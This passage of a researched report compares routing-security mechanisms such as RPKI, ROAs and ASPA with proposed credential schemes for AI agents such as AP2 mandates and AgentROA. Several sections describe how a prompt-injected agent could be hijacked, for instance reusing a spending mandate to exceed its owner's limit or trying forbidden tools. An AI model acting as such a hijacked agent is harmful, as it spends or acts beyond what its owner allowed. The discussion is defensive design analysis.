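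Of the 21,827 networks measured, 2,942 (13%) were protected from invalid routes and 1,127 (5%) did their own filtering. Yet Kentik found that invalid routes rarely spread to more than a third of the internet. This is because the networks that filter include many of the largest carriers, and a route that those carriers reject has few ways to spread. APNIC could observe the Cox leak of May 2025 only because its monitoring router deliberately accepts invalid routes.

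Between April and July 2026, Tian and colleagues measured where traffic goes by running 169.5 million traceroutes, tests that record the route a packet takes, towards IPv6 prefixes with invalid announcements. Fewer than 10% of the traceroutes went only towards the invalid origin when an acceptable route was also available, compared with about a quarter when there was no alternative.

A network that filters can still lose traffic to a false route. In the YouTube example, suppose a careful network rejects the false /24 and keeps the true /22. It hands its traffic to the next network on the way to YouTube. If that network has accepted the /24, the traffic goes to Pakistan anyway, and nothing in the careful network's router shows this. Tian and colleagues found cases where traffic started on an acceptable route and ended up on an invalid one.

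### Why it took so long

Engineers published the design of RPKI in 2012, but ROAs did not cover a majority of IPv4 routes until May 2024 (NANOG, *RPKI ROV Deployment Reaches Major Milestone*, 2024).

Early adopters gained little. A ROA protects its owner only if other networks reject invalid routes, and rejecting them is useful only if many prefixes have ROAs. Operators had as weak an incentive to filter as PCCW had in 2008, and filtering also risked outages in their own networks, as Huang, Geng and colleagues (2026) point out in *RPKI-based BGP Origin Attestation*.

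False alarms also made filtering less attractive. Huang and colleagues write that fewer than 1% of the thousands of invalid IPv4 routes come from real routing errors, and that most of the rest are legitimate routes with an outdated or mistaken ROA. Huang and colleagues have a reason to stress the problem because they are promoting their own remedy, but others have found it too. CableLabs, the cable industry's research body, describes cases where a provider announces a customer's addresses while the ROA still names the customer's network. It ran tests from more than 1,600 networks and found that 3.1% of invalid prefixes were unreachable from at least one network. That share is small, but the operator who turned on the filter would get the complaints.

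Huang and colleagues propose that routers check their own announcements before sending them and hold back any that are invalid. Geoff Huston, who analysed the Cox leak for APNIC, asked why Cox had not done this. A reader replied that routers can't validate their own routes. Huston answered that a published standard describes how to do it and that, as far as he knows, almost all manufacturers support it.

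Better tools and a few determined operators helped to break the deadlock. In RIPE's *Routing Transcript* (2026), the record of an operators' meeting in May, Tim Bruijnzeels of RIPE NCC said that about half of the early ROAs did not match the routes in use. Suggestions on the registry's website raised the share that matched to around 90%, and many of the remaining owners corrected theirs once networks began to drop their routes. Job Snijders, an engineer who has promoted RPKI for years, recalled at the same meeting that in 2020 operators were afraid to reject some 5,000 invalid routes. They agreed to do so when they saw how little traffic those routes carried.

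Some of the remaining gap is due to neglect. Gouda, Fontugne and Testart (2025) estimate that owners could secure nearly half of the uncovered IPv4 prefixes, and over 70% of the IPv6 ones, with minimal technical effort. About 15% of the organisations that have signed up for RPKI at ARIN have never created a ROA, according to Gorman's *Routing Security Update*.

Checking the whole path has proved much harder than checking the origin. In *BGP Security in Partial Deployment*, Lychev, Goldberg and Schapira (2013) studied protocols in which every network along the way signs the path. They found that these protocols would add very little to origin validation while only some networks used them, unless operators put security ahead of price and path length. Few of the 100 operators they surveyed planned to do so.

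A network that ranks customers' routes first will accept a false, unsigned route from a customer even when a provider offers a fully signed one. It can't reject all unsigned routes, because most routes would be unsigned for years. Origin validation avoids this problem because a router can discard an invalid route without requiring a ROA for every other route. One large carrier can therefore protect hundreds of networks that do nothing themselves, whereas a signed path is complete only if every network on it takes part.

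### A forged path, an unchecked route and a stolen password

On 17 August 2022, thieves used a forged path to steal about $235,000 from users of Celer Bridge, a service on Amazon's cloud for moving cryptocurrency between blockchains. The thieves announced a /24 containing the service's address through a small hosting company, with an AS path that ended in one of Amazon's network numbers. Amazon had ROAs for the surrounding addresses, but they allowed blocks as small as a /24, so the false route passed as valid. Amazon was announcing only a much larger block, so routers used the thieves' smaller one. Controlling the address let the thieves obtain a security certificate for Celer's website and serve visitors a page that sent their money to the thieves.

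A tighter maximum length would have made that announcement invalid. The thieves would then have had to forge a route to Amazon's full block, and that route would have competed with Amazon's own.

The disruption of 1.1.1.1, Cloudflare's public service for looking up internet addresses, had a different cause. On 27 June 2024 the Brazilian network Eletronet announced 1.1.1.1/32, a block containing only that one address. Cloudflare's ROA authorised only Cloudflare's network and allowed nothing smaller than a /24, so the announcement was invalid on both counts. Some networks accepted it anyway, and at least one large carrier treated it as a blackhole request, which operators send to have a provider discard traffic during an attack. By Cloudflare's account, the incident affected users on about 300 networks in 70 countries, though only a small share of users in most of those countries.

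Origin validation could not have prevented all the disruption. Around the same time, another Brazilian network leaked Cloudflare's genuine route for 1.1.1.0/24. That path ended with Cloudflare, so the route was valid, and even a network that checked every origin would have accepted it.

In Spain, an attacker used RPKI itself to cause an outage. On 3 January 2024 someone logged in to the RIPE NCC account of the telecoms company Orange España with the password "ripeadmin", which was in a public collection of stolen credentials. *New Milestones in RPKI ROV Adoption* (Madory and Snijders, 2024) reports that the intruder changed the company's RPKI settings so that many of its real routes became invalid. Networks around the world then rejected those routes, and Orange's customers lost service, even though the attacker had not redirected any traffic or touched any routers.

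The false settings did damage only because some networks were rejecting invalid routes, and the extent of the damage depended on how many did. An honest mistake can cause the same kind of damage. Kentik attributes a national outage in North Korea to a misconfigured ROA for the country's four IPv4 prefixes.

### A label against leaks

Two newer mechanisms are aimed at the path. The simpler one is the Only-to-Customer attribute in RFC 9234, the standard by Azimov and colleagues that adds business relations to BGP. When two routers open a session, each states its role, such as provider or customer. If the roles conflict, for instance because both claim to be the provider, the session does not open. The routers then attach a label to routes and follow these rules:

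1. A network that sends a route to a customer or a peer adds the label, containing its own number, unless the route already has one.
2. A network that receives an unlabelled route from a provider or a peer adds the label itself, with that neighbour's number.
3. A network does not send a labelled route to a provider or a peer.
4. A network rejects a labelled route from a customer. It also rejects one from a peer if the number in the label is not the peer's own.

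In the earlier leak, Hospital passed North's route for Bookshop to South. Under the standard, North labels the route when it sends it to Hospital. If Hospital's router follows the standard, it doesn't pass the route to South. If the router is too old to recognise the label, it forwards the route with the label intact, and South rejects it because a labelled route came from a customer. Either network can stop the leak, so Hospital and South don't have to adopt the standard together.

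The label is a defence against accidents, since it has no signature and an attacker can remove it. Herdes and Strickx call it the only safeguard against leaks at their source that doesn't depend on a network's own routing policy. Cloudflare's leak in Miami happened because its routing policy failed. But in January 2026, nearly four years after the standard appeared, Cloudflare was still testing whether router manufacturers had implemented it properly.

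### A signed list of providers

The other mechanism is Autonomous System Provider Authorization (ASPA). A network publishes a signed RPKI record that lists its providers, and other networks use these records to judge whether a path is plausible.

Suppose Bookshop's record lists North as its provider. North and South have no providers, so each publishes a record containing only the number 0, which belongs to no network. Hospital leaks the path "Hospital, North, Bookshop" to South. Because Hospital is South's customer, every step in the path, read from right to left, should lead from a customer to its provider.

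1. From Bookshop to North: Bookshop's record lists North, so this step passes.
2. From North to Hospital: North's record says it has no providers, so this step fails and South rejects the route.

If North had published no record, South would have had no evidence against the second step and would have accepted the route. Hospital's own record does not affect the result. A few records from the largest networks can therefore expose leaks by thousands of smaller ones.

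The test is looser for a route that comes from a provider, because it can properly go up from customer to provider, cross once between peers, and come down again. University, which buys its connection from South, would accept "South, North, Bookshop" because North and South could be peers. If South had failed to stop the leak, University would see "South, Hospital, North, Bookshop". University would reject this path because the upward part ends at North and the downward part starts at South, which leaves Hospital between them.

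ASPA would also make a theft like the one at Celer harder. The small hosting company would not have been on Amazon's list of providers, so the hosting company's own provider could have rejected the route. A forger could still invent a longer path in which no step contradicts a published record. As Bruijnzeels told the meeting, stopping such a forgery would take something like BGPsec, in which networks sign the path.

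If two peers sometimes act as provider and customer, the ASPA record must always list the provider, so ASPA will miss some leaks between them. The Only-to-Customer label can catch some of these leaks because a network can apply it to individual prefixes.

Networks have begun to publish ASPA records, but much less is known about who checks them. APNIC's *RPKI's 2025 year in review* (2026) counts 556 networks with a record at the end of 2025, up from 87 a year earlier, and at the time of writing about 0.5% of all networks had one. RIPE NCC added ASPA to its main website on 26 November 2025, and *Six Months of ASPA* (Bruijnzeels, 2026) reports more than 1,000 new records in its region within six months. AFRINIC's *NRO RPKI Program* reports that all five registries have promised to support ASPA by the end of 2026. The standard was still a draft in early 2026, and APNIC's review suggested it might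 be published late that year.

At the May meeting, Bruijnzeels presented a preliminary analysis of about 700,000 paths leading up to networks that declare no providers. ASPA records covered no part of 93.7% of them. Every step matched the records in 0.2% of the paths, and at least one step contradicted them in 0.5%. Roughly one in twelve of the paths with any coverage therefore failed the test, which he thought was too many. Some of these will be leaks, and others will have failed because owners forgot to list a provider, the same problem that made early ROAs unreliable.

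An exchange in Calgary has used ASPA to filter routes for three years. Snijders, who volunteers there, said it was rejecting about 470 of 175,000 routes, which he took to mean the system was working as intended. Another speaker, Ondřej Filip, warned of a problem on the meeting's own network. A partner had passed on one of his organisation's routes without telling it, and the network's validation rejected that route. The rejection was correct, but the meeting's network had only one provider, so it had no other path. Both men thought exchanges and well-connected networks were better places to start.

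### The power of the registries

RPKI makes the registries more powerful because routers now act on what they publish. Each registry is a trust anchor, so validators accept its top-level key without further proof. Organisations can run their own certificate authority beneath it, but few want to do the work. Gorman reports that 98% of the 8,403 organisations registered for RPKI at ARIN let ARIN run it for them.

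The harm a registry could do to a network depends on the method. If it revoked a certificate, the ROAs beneath it would disappear, and the network's routes would normally become "not found". Other networks would still accept them, so the owner would lose protection but stay online. If the registry instead published a ROA naming a different network, the owner's routes would become invalid, and the result would look like Orange's outage. A court or government with authority over a registry might order this. The outages in Spain and North Korea show that the mechanism works, but they came from a theft and a mistake, so they are not evidence that any registry has abused it.

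A registry's trust anchor also covers more addresses than it needs to, so the registry could in principle issue certificates for addresses that belong to another registry's region. ARIN's *NRO RPKI Program* (2025) reports that the registries have drafted a specification to deal with trust anchors that claim addresses outside their authority. Engineers had commented on the first draft by the end of 2025, and the registries were discussing how to change it.

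Ordinary maintenance carries risks too. On 4 May 2026 a ten-year-old certificate at RIPE NCC expired because nobody had automated its renewal. This interrupted communication with organisations that run their own certificate authorities, but their existing ROAs stayed valid. RIPE NCC is also introducing a policy of revoking certificate authorities that have been out of order for 90 days. About 125 authorities, roughly a third of those in its region, were out of order and slowed down everyone's validators. Staff decided to revoke them by hand at first, in case a faulty database query removed authorities that still worked.

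The registries' defenders can reasonably reply that somebody has to record who holds which addresses, and that the registries did so long before RPKI. Each network can also ignore a ROA, but it would have to notice the problem first. Before RPKI, a wrong entry in a registry's records usually had no effect until a person acted on it, whereas a wrong ROA can cut off a network within an hour or two. As more operators adopt filtering, a wrong ROA will cut the network off from more of the internet.

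## Could agents carry proof of who they act for and what they may do?

A ROA answers one question about a route, which is whether the network at its origin may announce that prefix. When a repair shop's agent orders a part from a supplier's agent, the supplier has more to check. Digital signatures can help. Only the holder of a secret key can make one, and anyone with the matching public key can confirm that this key signed the message and that nobody has altered it since. But a signature could establish any of five things:

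1. Which software is calling, such as an agent made by a particular company.
2. Which owner it acts for, here the repair shop.
3. What the owner allowed: one part for a 2018 Camry, for up to $200, by Friday.
4. What the two sides agreed: a reconditioned part at $140.
5. What was done: the payment went through and the part left the warehouse.

Proving one of these doesn't prove the others. A thief can run the same well-known software as the repair shop, and the shop's real agent can place an order that the shop never allowed.

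### Which schemes cover what

A2A's signed agent cards link an agent's description to the organisation that published it, but they don't cover individual orders. With Web Bot Auth, a program signs each web request it sends, and the website looks up the public key to confirm which operator sent it. This could help Walmart tell Meta's Muse from an imitation, but it wouldn't show which customer Muse was shopping for. Reid and colleagues suggest that firms add such markers to their agents' requests even where websites don't enforce them. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, launched in October 2025, uses similar signatures so that shops can recognise agents Visa has approved.

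*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South et al., 2025) also covers the owner and the owner's permission. It extends OAuth with linked tokens that identify the owner and the agent and record what the owner has allowed the agent to do.

The payment schemes cover the most. AP2, the payments protocol that Google created, uses signed documents to record the owner's limits, the agreed order and the payment. Google and Mastercard also developed a companion, Verifiable Intent, which The Paypers' *Google donates Agent Payments Protocol to FIDO Alliance* describes as a tamper-proof log of the actions a user has authorised.

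| What the supplier wants to know | Schemes with signed evidence of it |
|---|---|
| Which software is calling | Web Bot Auth, Visa's protocol, authenticated delegation |
| Which owner it acts for | A2A cards (for a firm's own agent), authenticated delegation, AP2 |
| What the owner allowed | Authenticated delegation, AP2, Verifiable Intent |
| What the two sides agreed | AP2 |
| What was done | AP2 (order and payment only), Verifiable Intent |

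### A purchase with signed mandates

In AP2, a "mandate" is a signed document that records an owner's authority. The *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* describes how an agent can buy something while its owner is away. For the repair shop, the messages would run as follows.

1. The shop's owner asks for the part, and the agent drafts two "open" mandates. The checkout mandate lists the acceptable parts and suppliers. The payment mandate sets a maximum of $200. Both expire on Friday.
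2. An ordinary screen, with no AI model behind it, shows the drafts to the owner, who approves them with a face scan. The software then signs them with the owner's key. The mandates contain the agent's public key, so no other program can use them.
3. The owner leaves. The agent picks the reconditioned part, and the supplier sends back a signed checkout for it at $140.
4. The agent signs two "closed" mandates, one accepting this checkout and one authorising payment for it. Each contains a digital fingerprint of the checkout, a short code that would no longer match if anyone changed the part or the price.
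5. The agent sends both payment mandates, open and closed, to a credential provider such as a digital wallet. The provider checks the signatures, confirms that $140 is within the limit and issues a payment token for this purchase.
6. The agent sends the token and both checkout mandates to the supplier, which confirms that the owner allowed this part and this supplier.
7. The supplier's payment processor checks that the payment mandate matches the checkout, and takes the money.
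8. The supplier signs a receipt for the order, and the processor signs one for the payment.

The $200 maximum is in the payment mandate, so the supplier can check the order without learning the most the shop would have paid. But AP2 allows a supplier to process its own payments, and such a supplier might see the maximum after the sale and use it in the next negotiation.

AP2 assumes that nobody can reliably prevent prompt injection, so it treats every agent as a potential attacker and leaves all the checking to ordinary code. An attacker who controlled the shop's agent could make it choose the worse of the two listed parts, but couldn't make it spend $500 or pay an unlisted supplier.

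The weak point is repeated use. Suppose the hijacked agent uses the same open mandate to buy a $140 part from each of two listed suppliers. Each purchase is under $200, but the total is $280. The AP2 specification, *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, forbids an agent to reuse a mandate unless it has received a signed rejection of the first attempt. Agent makers can enforce this by keeping the agent's key behind ordinary code that the AI model can't bypass. Credential providers may also refuse the second purchase, but AP2 doesn't require them to. If the shop's provider doesn't check for reuse, the shop depends on its agent's maker to prevent it.

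The specification also leaves out delegation from one shopping agent to another. If the shop's agent hired a specialist agent to find the part, the shop's agent would have no standard way under AP2 to pass on only some of its authority.

### AgentROA and delegation that can only narrow

*Agent Route Origin Authorization (AgentROA)* (Michalak, 2026) proposes that agents carry signed authorisations, an idea it takes from RPKI. An agent starts work with a signed "envelope" that states the agent's name, the tools it may use, an expiry time and, optionally, a spending limit. The agent must show the envelope whenever it uses a tool. A separate program, the border gateway, checks the envelope and either forwards the request or refuses it. Because the gateway runs outside the agent, it still blocks the request if a planted instruction leads the agent to try a forbidden tool.

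When an agent delegates work, it signs a further document for the next agent. If n counts the handovers since the owner's original envelope, each one has to satisfy

tools(n) ⊆ tools(n − 1)

budget(n) ≤ budget(n − 1)

The first line means an agent can pass on only tools it already has. For example, a company lets its procurement agent search catalogues and place orders up to $20,000. The agent gives a helper permission to search. If the helper then tries to give a third agent permission to place orders, the gateway blocks this because the helper never had that permission.

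The spending rule is much weaker than it looks. The procurement agent could give two helpers a ceiling of $20,000 each and satisfy the rule, although together they could spend $40,000. The draft's step-by-step procedure also never compares an order's price with the ceiling. And if the first helper's document leaves the budget blank, the procedure has nothing to compare the next document's ceiling with, so the first helper could give a third agent a ceiling of $50,000. A revision could fix all of this by treating a blank as the previous ceiling and keeping a running total for the whole chain.

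The comparison with RPKI holds only in part. A ROA is a public record that any network can use to check a stranger's announcement. AgentROA's envelopes come from the company that deploys the agent, and the gateway typically guards that company's own tools and payments. The draft has a setting that allows or forbids delegation to another organisation, but it leaves others to work out the terms between organisations. AgentROA therefore does more to protect owners from their own agents than to help strangers trust each other. However, a company can benefit from it without waiting for anyone else, because it can reject every request from its own agents that has no envelope. Network operators can't do the same with routes that have no ROA.

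AgentROA is an internet-draft with no official standing. Anyone may submit a draft to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the body that publishes the internet's technical standards, and it lapses after six months unless someone renews it. Michalak was the only author, no IETF group adopted the draft, and it expired in October 2026. In April, Michalak's company, Nivalto (2026), had notified the IETF of a pending patent application related to the draft and would not commit to any licensing terms. That would make other companies hesitate to build on it.

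### A spending limit that changed during the negotiation

Reid and colleagues give an example that tests all these schemes. A company authorises its procurement agent to spend up to $20,000 on server hardware. The agent negotiates with a seller's agent for several days. Partway through, someone at the company realises that the limit should have been $10,000 and corrects it in the company's access system. But the agent checked its authority only at the start, so it closes a deal above the new limit.

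If the price was $16,000, for instance, the possible checks would give these results:

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Is the signature on the mandate genuine? | Passes, because the company did sign it |
| Has the mandate expired? | Passes, unless it ran out during the negotiation |
| Is the price within the limit in the mandate? | Passes, because the mandate still has the $20,000 limit |
| Did a delegation widen the limit? | Passes, because nobody delegated anything |
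| Has the company's policy changed since it signed? | Fails, if the change reached the policy being checked |
| Does the company's system approve $16,000 now? | Fails |

A seller can run the first three checks and find nothing wrong. Only the last two checks compare the mandate with what the company currently wants, and they require information from inside the company.

AgentROA's text requires the comparison with current policy. Each envelope contains a digital fingerprint of the policy in force when the company signed it, and the gateway must refuse the envelope if the policy has since changed. This would have stopped the purchase, provided that staff had corrected the policy document as well as the access system. However, even correcting a spelling mistake in the policy would invalidate every existing envelope. The draft's step-by-step procedure also omits the comparison and checks only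 that later delegations refer to the same policy as the first envelope, so a programmer who followed the procedure alone would let the $16,000 order through.

Reid and colleagues recommend the last check in the table, in which the agent confirms its authority immediately before committing. Having ordinary software make this check would be safer, since an agent that skipped it once could skip it again. They also suggest that the marketplace offer a cooling-off period, which would give the company time to cancel a mistaken purchase but wouldn't prevent one. The seller would have to hold the servers in the meantime.

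### What it takes to revoke a mandate

The company could also revoke the mandate, which means cancelling it before it expires. For this to stop the purchase, several things have to be in place:

- The mandate needs its own identifier, so that the company can cancel it without cancelling everything else the agent does.
- The company needs a place to publish the cancellation, signed so that nobody else can cancel it falsely.
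- Whoever approves the purchase has to look there at the moment of commitment.
- The parties need a rule for what happens when they can't reach the list, or when an order and a cancellation cross.

The third of these is hard in an open environment. Reid and colleagues explain that nobody can reliably announce that a credential is no longer valid unless a central provider stays in contact with everyone who might check it. RPKI has public repositories for this purpose, but changes to ROAs still take an hour or two to affect routing.

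AgentROA proposes that a registry send gateways numbered updates, so each gateway can tell if it has missed one. A gateway that can't reach the registry may continue with its stored copy but must mark its receipts as "degraded", or the company can set it to refuse everything. Continuing seems reasonable for a $140 car part, but a $16,000 order could probably wait. A technical standard can provide for recording the times of an order and a cancellation, but someone still has to decide who pays when a seller ships goods in the ten minutes before it learns of the cancellation.

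AP2 relies mainly on mandates expiring quickly. It recommends that a mandate last only as long as the agent needs to finish its task, and the mandates in its published examples last one hour. It also calls for agent makers to give owners a way to manage active mandates, but defines no message for telling a wallet or supplier to stop accepting one. With a one-hour mandate, the procurement agent would soon have needed a new signature, and the new mandate would have had the $10,000 limit. But an owner who had to approve each mandate in person would do so 72 times in a three-day negotiation. Reid and colleagues also note that frequent reissue doesn't suit long-running agents well.

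The company could avoid most of this by letting the agent negotiate without the power to commit, then signing a mandate for the final deal. AP2 supports this by letting a merchant ask the owner to return and approve the purchase. The company would then see the $16,000 price before agreeing to it. The disadvantage is that the agent can't accept a good offer when no one is available to approve it, such as overnight.

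### What a valid signature leaves unsettled

A signature on a false stock report helps the buyer prove later who made the report, which matters if a court or marketplace will hear the complaint. The signature doesn't prompt the buyer's agent to check the stock, and agents in the Salesforce study never went back to a source to check such claims.

Signed records of past actions have the same limit. As Reid and colleagues explain, signing a record commits the signer to its accuracy but doesn't prove that the action happened. AgentROA's receipts are even weaker evidence of what was done. The gateway signs them before it forwards a permitted request, so they prove only that it allowed the request, which may then have failed.

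A signature also doesn't make a deal fair. If the repair shop's agent paid $199 for a part that other suppliers sell for $140, every AP2 check would pass. According to the documentation, the limits restrict how much a bad decision can cost but leave the decision to the agent.

Two honest agents can also read the same signed document differently. Reid and colleagues give "deadline" and "authorised" as examples of fields that can mean different things to each side. A repair shop might use "authorised" to mean that the supplier may reserve the part, while the supplier reads it as permission to ship the part and charge for it. Both signatures would be valid, and both owners could sincerely claim that their agent had followed instructions.

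AP2's documentation could lead to a mistake of this kind. It defines the maximum payment as a whole number of cents, and in one complete example a limit of 20000 applies to a pair of shoes that costs $199. Elsewhere, the example for the same field shows a maximum of 100.50, which only makes sense in dollars. A programmer who copied the second example could read a signed limit of 20000 as $20,000 instead of $200, even if nobody had forged or altered anything.

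Reid and colleagues suggest that trading partners agree on what key words mean, and that both agents restate the terms of a deal in a fixed format before they commit. Restating the terms would probably catch the error over cents, as long as the format requires a currency symbol and a decimal point. It would help less with "authorised", because both agents could repeat the word and still interpret it differently.

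### Who would issue the credentials?

The registries that allocate internet addresses were the obvious issuers of RPKI certificates, but no organization allocates agents. Anyone can quickly start a thousand of them and create new keys for free.

Linking agents to their owners matters most for reputation. Reid and colleagues report that security researchers could trace the more than 1.5 million agents on Moltbook to about 17,000 people, an average of roughly 88 agents each. If each agent had its own key and no link to its owner, one person could write 88 apparently independent recommendations for the same shop. A dishonest seller could also abandon a bad reputation by making a new key.

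According to Reid and colleagues, the technical formats for agent credentials are mature, but no widely trusted issuer exists. Agent companies can issue credentials to the agents they host but have no reason to do so for agents that people run themselves. Reid and colleagues compare this gap to the one Let's Encrypt filled for websites. This free, automated service issues the certificates that let browsers open secure connections, and its use became nearly universal. They think a standards body with government funding might be best placed to organise an equivalent for agents, but none has done so.

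Let's Encrypt suggests a partial solution. It checks that an applicant controls a web address, and the web already has registries for those. A company with a website can publish its agents' keys there, as with A2A cards and Web Bot Auth. A buyer then knows that an agent belongs to whoever controls partsupplier.example, which is useful if the buyer already trusts that business. It is less useful with strangers, since a fraudster can register a web address too. Most shoppers don't have a web address where they could publish their agents' keys.

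AP2 describes two arrangements for shoppers. In one, an outside issuer, which could be a bank, gives the shopper a credential that works with many agents. In the other, the agent's maker signs to confirm that the shopper gave consent, so every shop has to decide which makers to trust. With 30 agent makers and 1,000 shops, that could mean 30,000 decisions. Each shop would also have to take the word of a company that profits when the purchase goes through. Amazon, which is already in dispute with Meta over Muse, would have little reason to accept Meta's assurance.

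Banks and card networks therefore look like the most plausible issuers of such proof for purchases. They already check customers' identities, have contracts with shops and handle disputed payments. If they issued it, shopping by agent would become a federated system with common rules, but other dealings between strangers' agents would still have no issuer. The card networks would also gain some of the power that registries have over routing, because an agent without their approval might be unable to buy anything.

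### How far adoption has got

The payment schemes have moved into a standards body whose members include many of the companies the schemes would affect. PPC Land's *FIDO Alliance forms working groups to lock down AI agent payments* reports that on 28 April 2026 Google donated AP2 to the FIDO Alliance, an industry group known for passkeys, which replace passwords. Mastercard contributed Verifiable Intent. Members from Mastercard and Visa chair the group working on payments, according to the FIDO Alliance. Members from CVS Health, Google and OpenAI chair a second group, on how agents prove their identity and authority. One of its vice-chairs comes from Amazon, which blocks other firms' agents.

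These are still drafts. FIDO Alliance's *Standards for Trusted Agentic Interactions* presents the two contributions as a foundation that members will evaluate and develop. AP2 has already changed a good deal since PayPal described a version with separate "cart", "intent" and "payment" mandates, which the open and closed mandates have replaced. AP2's sample programs imitate payment companies, so developers can try them without moving money.

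Membership of a working group is weak evidence of use. The equivalents of the RPKI figures would be the share of agents that carry a credential and the share of businesses that turn away agents without a valid one. For now there is only a general assessment. The Australian government's August 2026 summary of the work by Reid and colleagues describes the necessary infrastructure, including identity registers, as "not widely established". Precise figures will be harder to get than they were for RPKI, because anyone can count ROAs, which are public, but only the companies involved in a purchase see its mandates.

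## How far do the lessons of routing carry over to agents?

The routing record is a reason to worry about agents only if their owners are in roughly the same position as network operators. We can set out the worry as four premises:

1. Separate owners: each sets its own policy and looks after its own interests.
2. No common authority: nobody can order all the owners to fix a fault or settle a dispute.
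3. Costly checks: it is cheaper to accept a stranger's claim than to check it.
4. Harm to third parties: much of the loss falls on people who have no contract with those responsible.

If all four hold, owners will tend to check too little and let disputes run too long, as network operators have, because others bear much of the loss. All four held when PCCW passed on the false route to YouTube.

### Which premises hold, and where

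The answer depends on which of the three settings described by Reid and colleagues the agents are in.

| Premise | One organisation runs every agent | Owners share a marketplace's rules | Strangers meet on the open web |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate owners | No | Yes | Yes |
| No common authority | No | Partly: the marketplace can suspend a member | Yes |
| Costly checks | Less often, since the organisation can inspect its own records | Often | Usually |
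| Harm to third parties | Depends on the failure | Depends on the failure | Depends on the failure |

The comparison is therefore best suited to the open web, where firms' agents so far have the fewest dealings with one another.

Some companies have a good deal of power over agent protocols. *From TCP/IP to MCP* (Bucknall, Byrley and Hammond, 2026), the closest published comparison of internet and agent protocols, examines who controls the rules. The foundation that looks after MCP and A2A caps its top tier of membership at eight companies, among them Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Each appoints one member of the governing board, while the next tier shares a single seat. MCP's two lead maintainers are appointed for life and have the final say. By contrast, anyone may take part in the IETF's work on internet standards, and a committee of ten randomly chosen volunteers appoints its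 leaders. Big companies have plenty of influence at the IETF too, because they pay staff to participate.

Controlling a protocol gives only limited authority. MCP's maintainers can change the format of a request, but they can't make a supplier tell the truth about its stock. However, they can change the official software kits that thousands of developers use, and a model company can change the behaviour of many owners' agents with one update. Network operators had no equally easy way to correct the settings for route flap damping.

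This power may be hard to use once a protocol is popular. In April 2026 the security company OX Security reported that MCP's official kits pass a start-up command to the computer's operating system without checking it. Anyone who can alter the settings file could therefore run their own code. Anthropic replied that the developers of each application are responsible for protecting that file. Bucknall and colleagues point out that one proposed fix would have broken start-up for every existing server launched this way. MCP had about 70,000 servers within 15 months of its launch, whereas the internet took about two decades to reach a similar number of computers. MCP's designers therefore had much less time to fix mistakes before many people depended on the protocol.

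The premise that the harm falls on third parties is the weakest, because when an agent acts on a false stock report, its owner usually bears the loss. The premise holds better when agents copy a planted instruction into files for other firms, or when sellers' agents keep prices high for everyone.

### Where agents differ from networks

A BGP announcement has a few fixed fields, so a router can check it against a list and reject it automatically. An agent may instead receive a paragraph saying that a hose "should fit most Camrys", which no filter can mark valid or invalid. Unlike a router, though, the agent can ask which model years the seller means. *Instantiating the Knowledge Plane* (2026), which considers agents that would help manage the internet's separate networks, describes the choice between structured protocols and free-form messages. A structured protocol lets the parties agree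 in advance on what data to share, but the format can be limiting and soon becomes hard to change.

Registries record who holds each prefix, so networks can use a ROA to check whether another network may originate it. Most commercial claims have no such record. Du and colleagues give the example of two weather agents that return contradictory forecasts. Both may be honest, and no registry could record in advance which is right. They also note that finding an agent is more like using a search engine than looking up an exact name. Whoever ranks the results therefore influences which supplier a buyer's agent contacts, even if every supplier describes itself truthfully.

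**Reversibility.** Once PCCW withdrew the false route, YouTube's traffic went back to YouTube. But if a shop's agent tells a supplier that it can pay up to $200, the supplier can't unlearn this. Reid and colleagues explain that an owner can't reverse a payment, order or disclosure on its own once it has reached another organisation. The owner needs the other side's cooperation, a contract or a court, all of which work at human speed. The difference is partly one of degree, because routing failures can also do permanent damage, as they did to users of Celer Bridge. Even so, detecting a failure within minutes will often be less useful for agents than for networks.

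Networks keep the same identifying number for years, and their engineers meet at conferences, so a peering agreement can rest on a handshake. An agent may exist for one task and then disappear, and nobody can fine or dismiss it. Reid and colleagues describe a seller's agent that behaves well in many small deals and then cheats in a large one. An agent's short life matters less when the buyer knows who owns it. Walmart's agent might last ten seconds, but the buyer can still complain to Walmart. The routing record is a poor guide to dealings in which nobody can identify the owner, because network operators seldom dealt with anyone so anonymous.

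### Can agents get around closed companies?

Marro and Torr (2025), in *LLM Agents Are the Antidote to Walled Gardens*, are much more hopeful about how agents will affect relations between companies. They argue that online services stay closed because connecting two systems takes expensive engineering and because a company earns more when its customers find it hard to leave.

Marro and Torr think agents weaken both obstacles. An agent can work out that "client_name" in one system means "customer" in another, and write the code to convert the data. If a company offers no connection for outside software, an agent can use its website as a person would. For example, a shop that wants to change its accounting software could have an agent read years of invoices off the screen and enter them into the new program. Marro and Torr conclude that connection between services is becoming "effectively unavoidable".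 If so, a dispute between two companies would do less harm, because their customers would have another way to connect the two services.

Sharma, de Vos and colleagues (2025), in *Collaborative Agentic AI Needs Interoperability Across Ecosystems*, doubt that translation is a lasting solution. Translators go out of date when either system changes, and they give attackers another target. The number needed also grows quickly. Connecting every pair of the eight agent schemes the paper compares would take 28 two-way translators. Sharma and colleagues prefer a small set of shared standards. Marro and Torr's partial answer is that an agent could write each translator when somebody needs it. But they accept that an agent may invent a match between two fields or leave one out, and so corrupt data without anyone noticing.

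A bigger difficulty is that many closed companies don't have a translation problem. Cogent and Hurricane Electric used the same protocol throughout their IPv6 dispute, and Amazon understood what Muse was trying to buy. *Toward Agentic AI-Ready Workflows in Built Environment Organizations* (2026), a review of research on construction and property firms, similarly finds that the studies it covers handle file formats fairly well but barely address whether firms will open their data to one another's agents.

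Marro and Torr expected companies to resist. They mention a Cloudflare tool that leads suspected AI crawlers through decoy pages of nonsense. They also warn that a popular agent could itself become a gatekeeper by favouring services that pay its maker. Their argument seems right that agents lower the cost of moving data, but too optimistic about whether companies will allow it. Agents should make it easier to leave a company that tolerates them or can't detect them, but they help much less if the company can recognise them and wants to keep them out.

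### Higher prices with nothing broken

Most failures in the routing record leave someone without a service, so somebody complains. But pricing software can harm customers without interrupting any service, and Reid and colleagues point out that the firms using it usually benefit at consumers' expense.

Suppose two petrol stations face each other across a road. Each sells 500 litres an hour at a margin of 10 cents a litre, and so earns €50 an hour. If one cuts its price by 2 cents and takes 300 litres an hour from the other, it earns €64. When the rival matches the cut, both sell 500 litres again and earn only €40. The speed of the rival's response decides whether the cut was worthwhile:

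| What the station does | Its earnings over 20 hours |
|---|---|
| Keeps its price | €1,000 |
| Cuts, and the rival matches after ten hours | €1,040 |
| Cuts, and the rival matches after six minutes | €802 |

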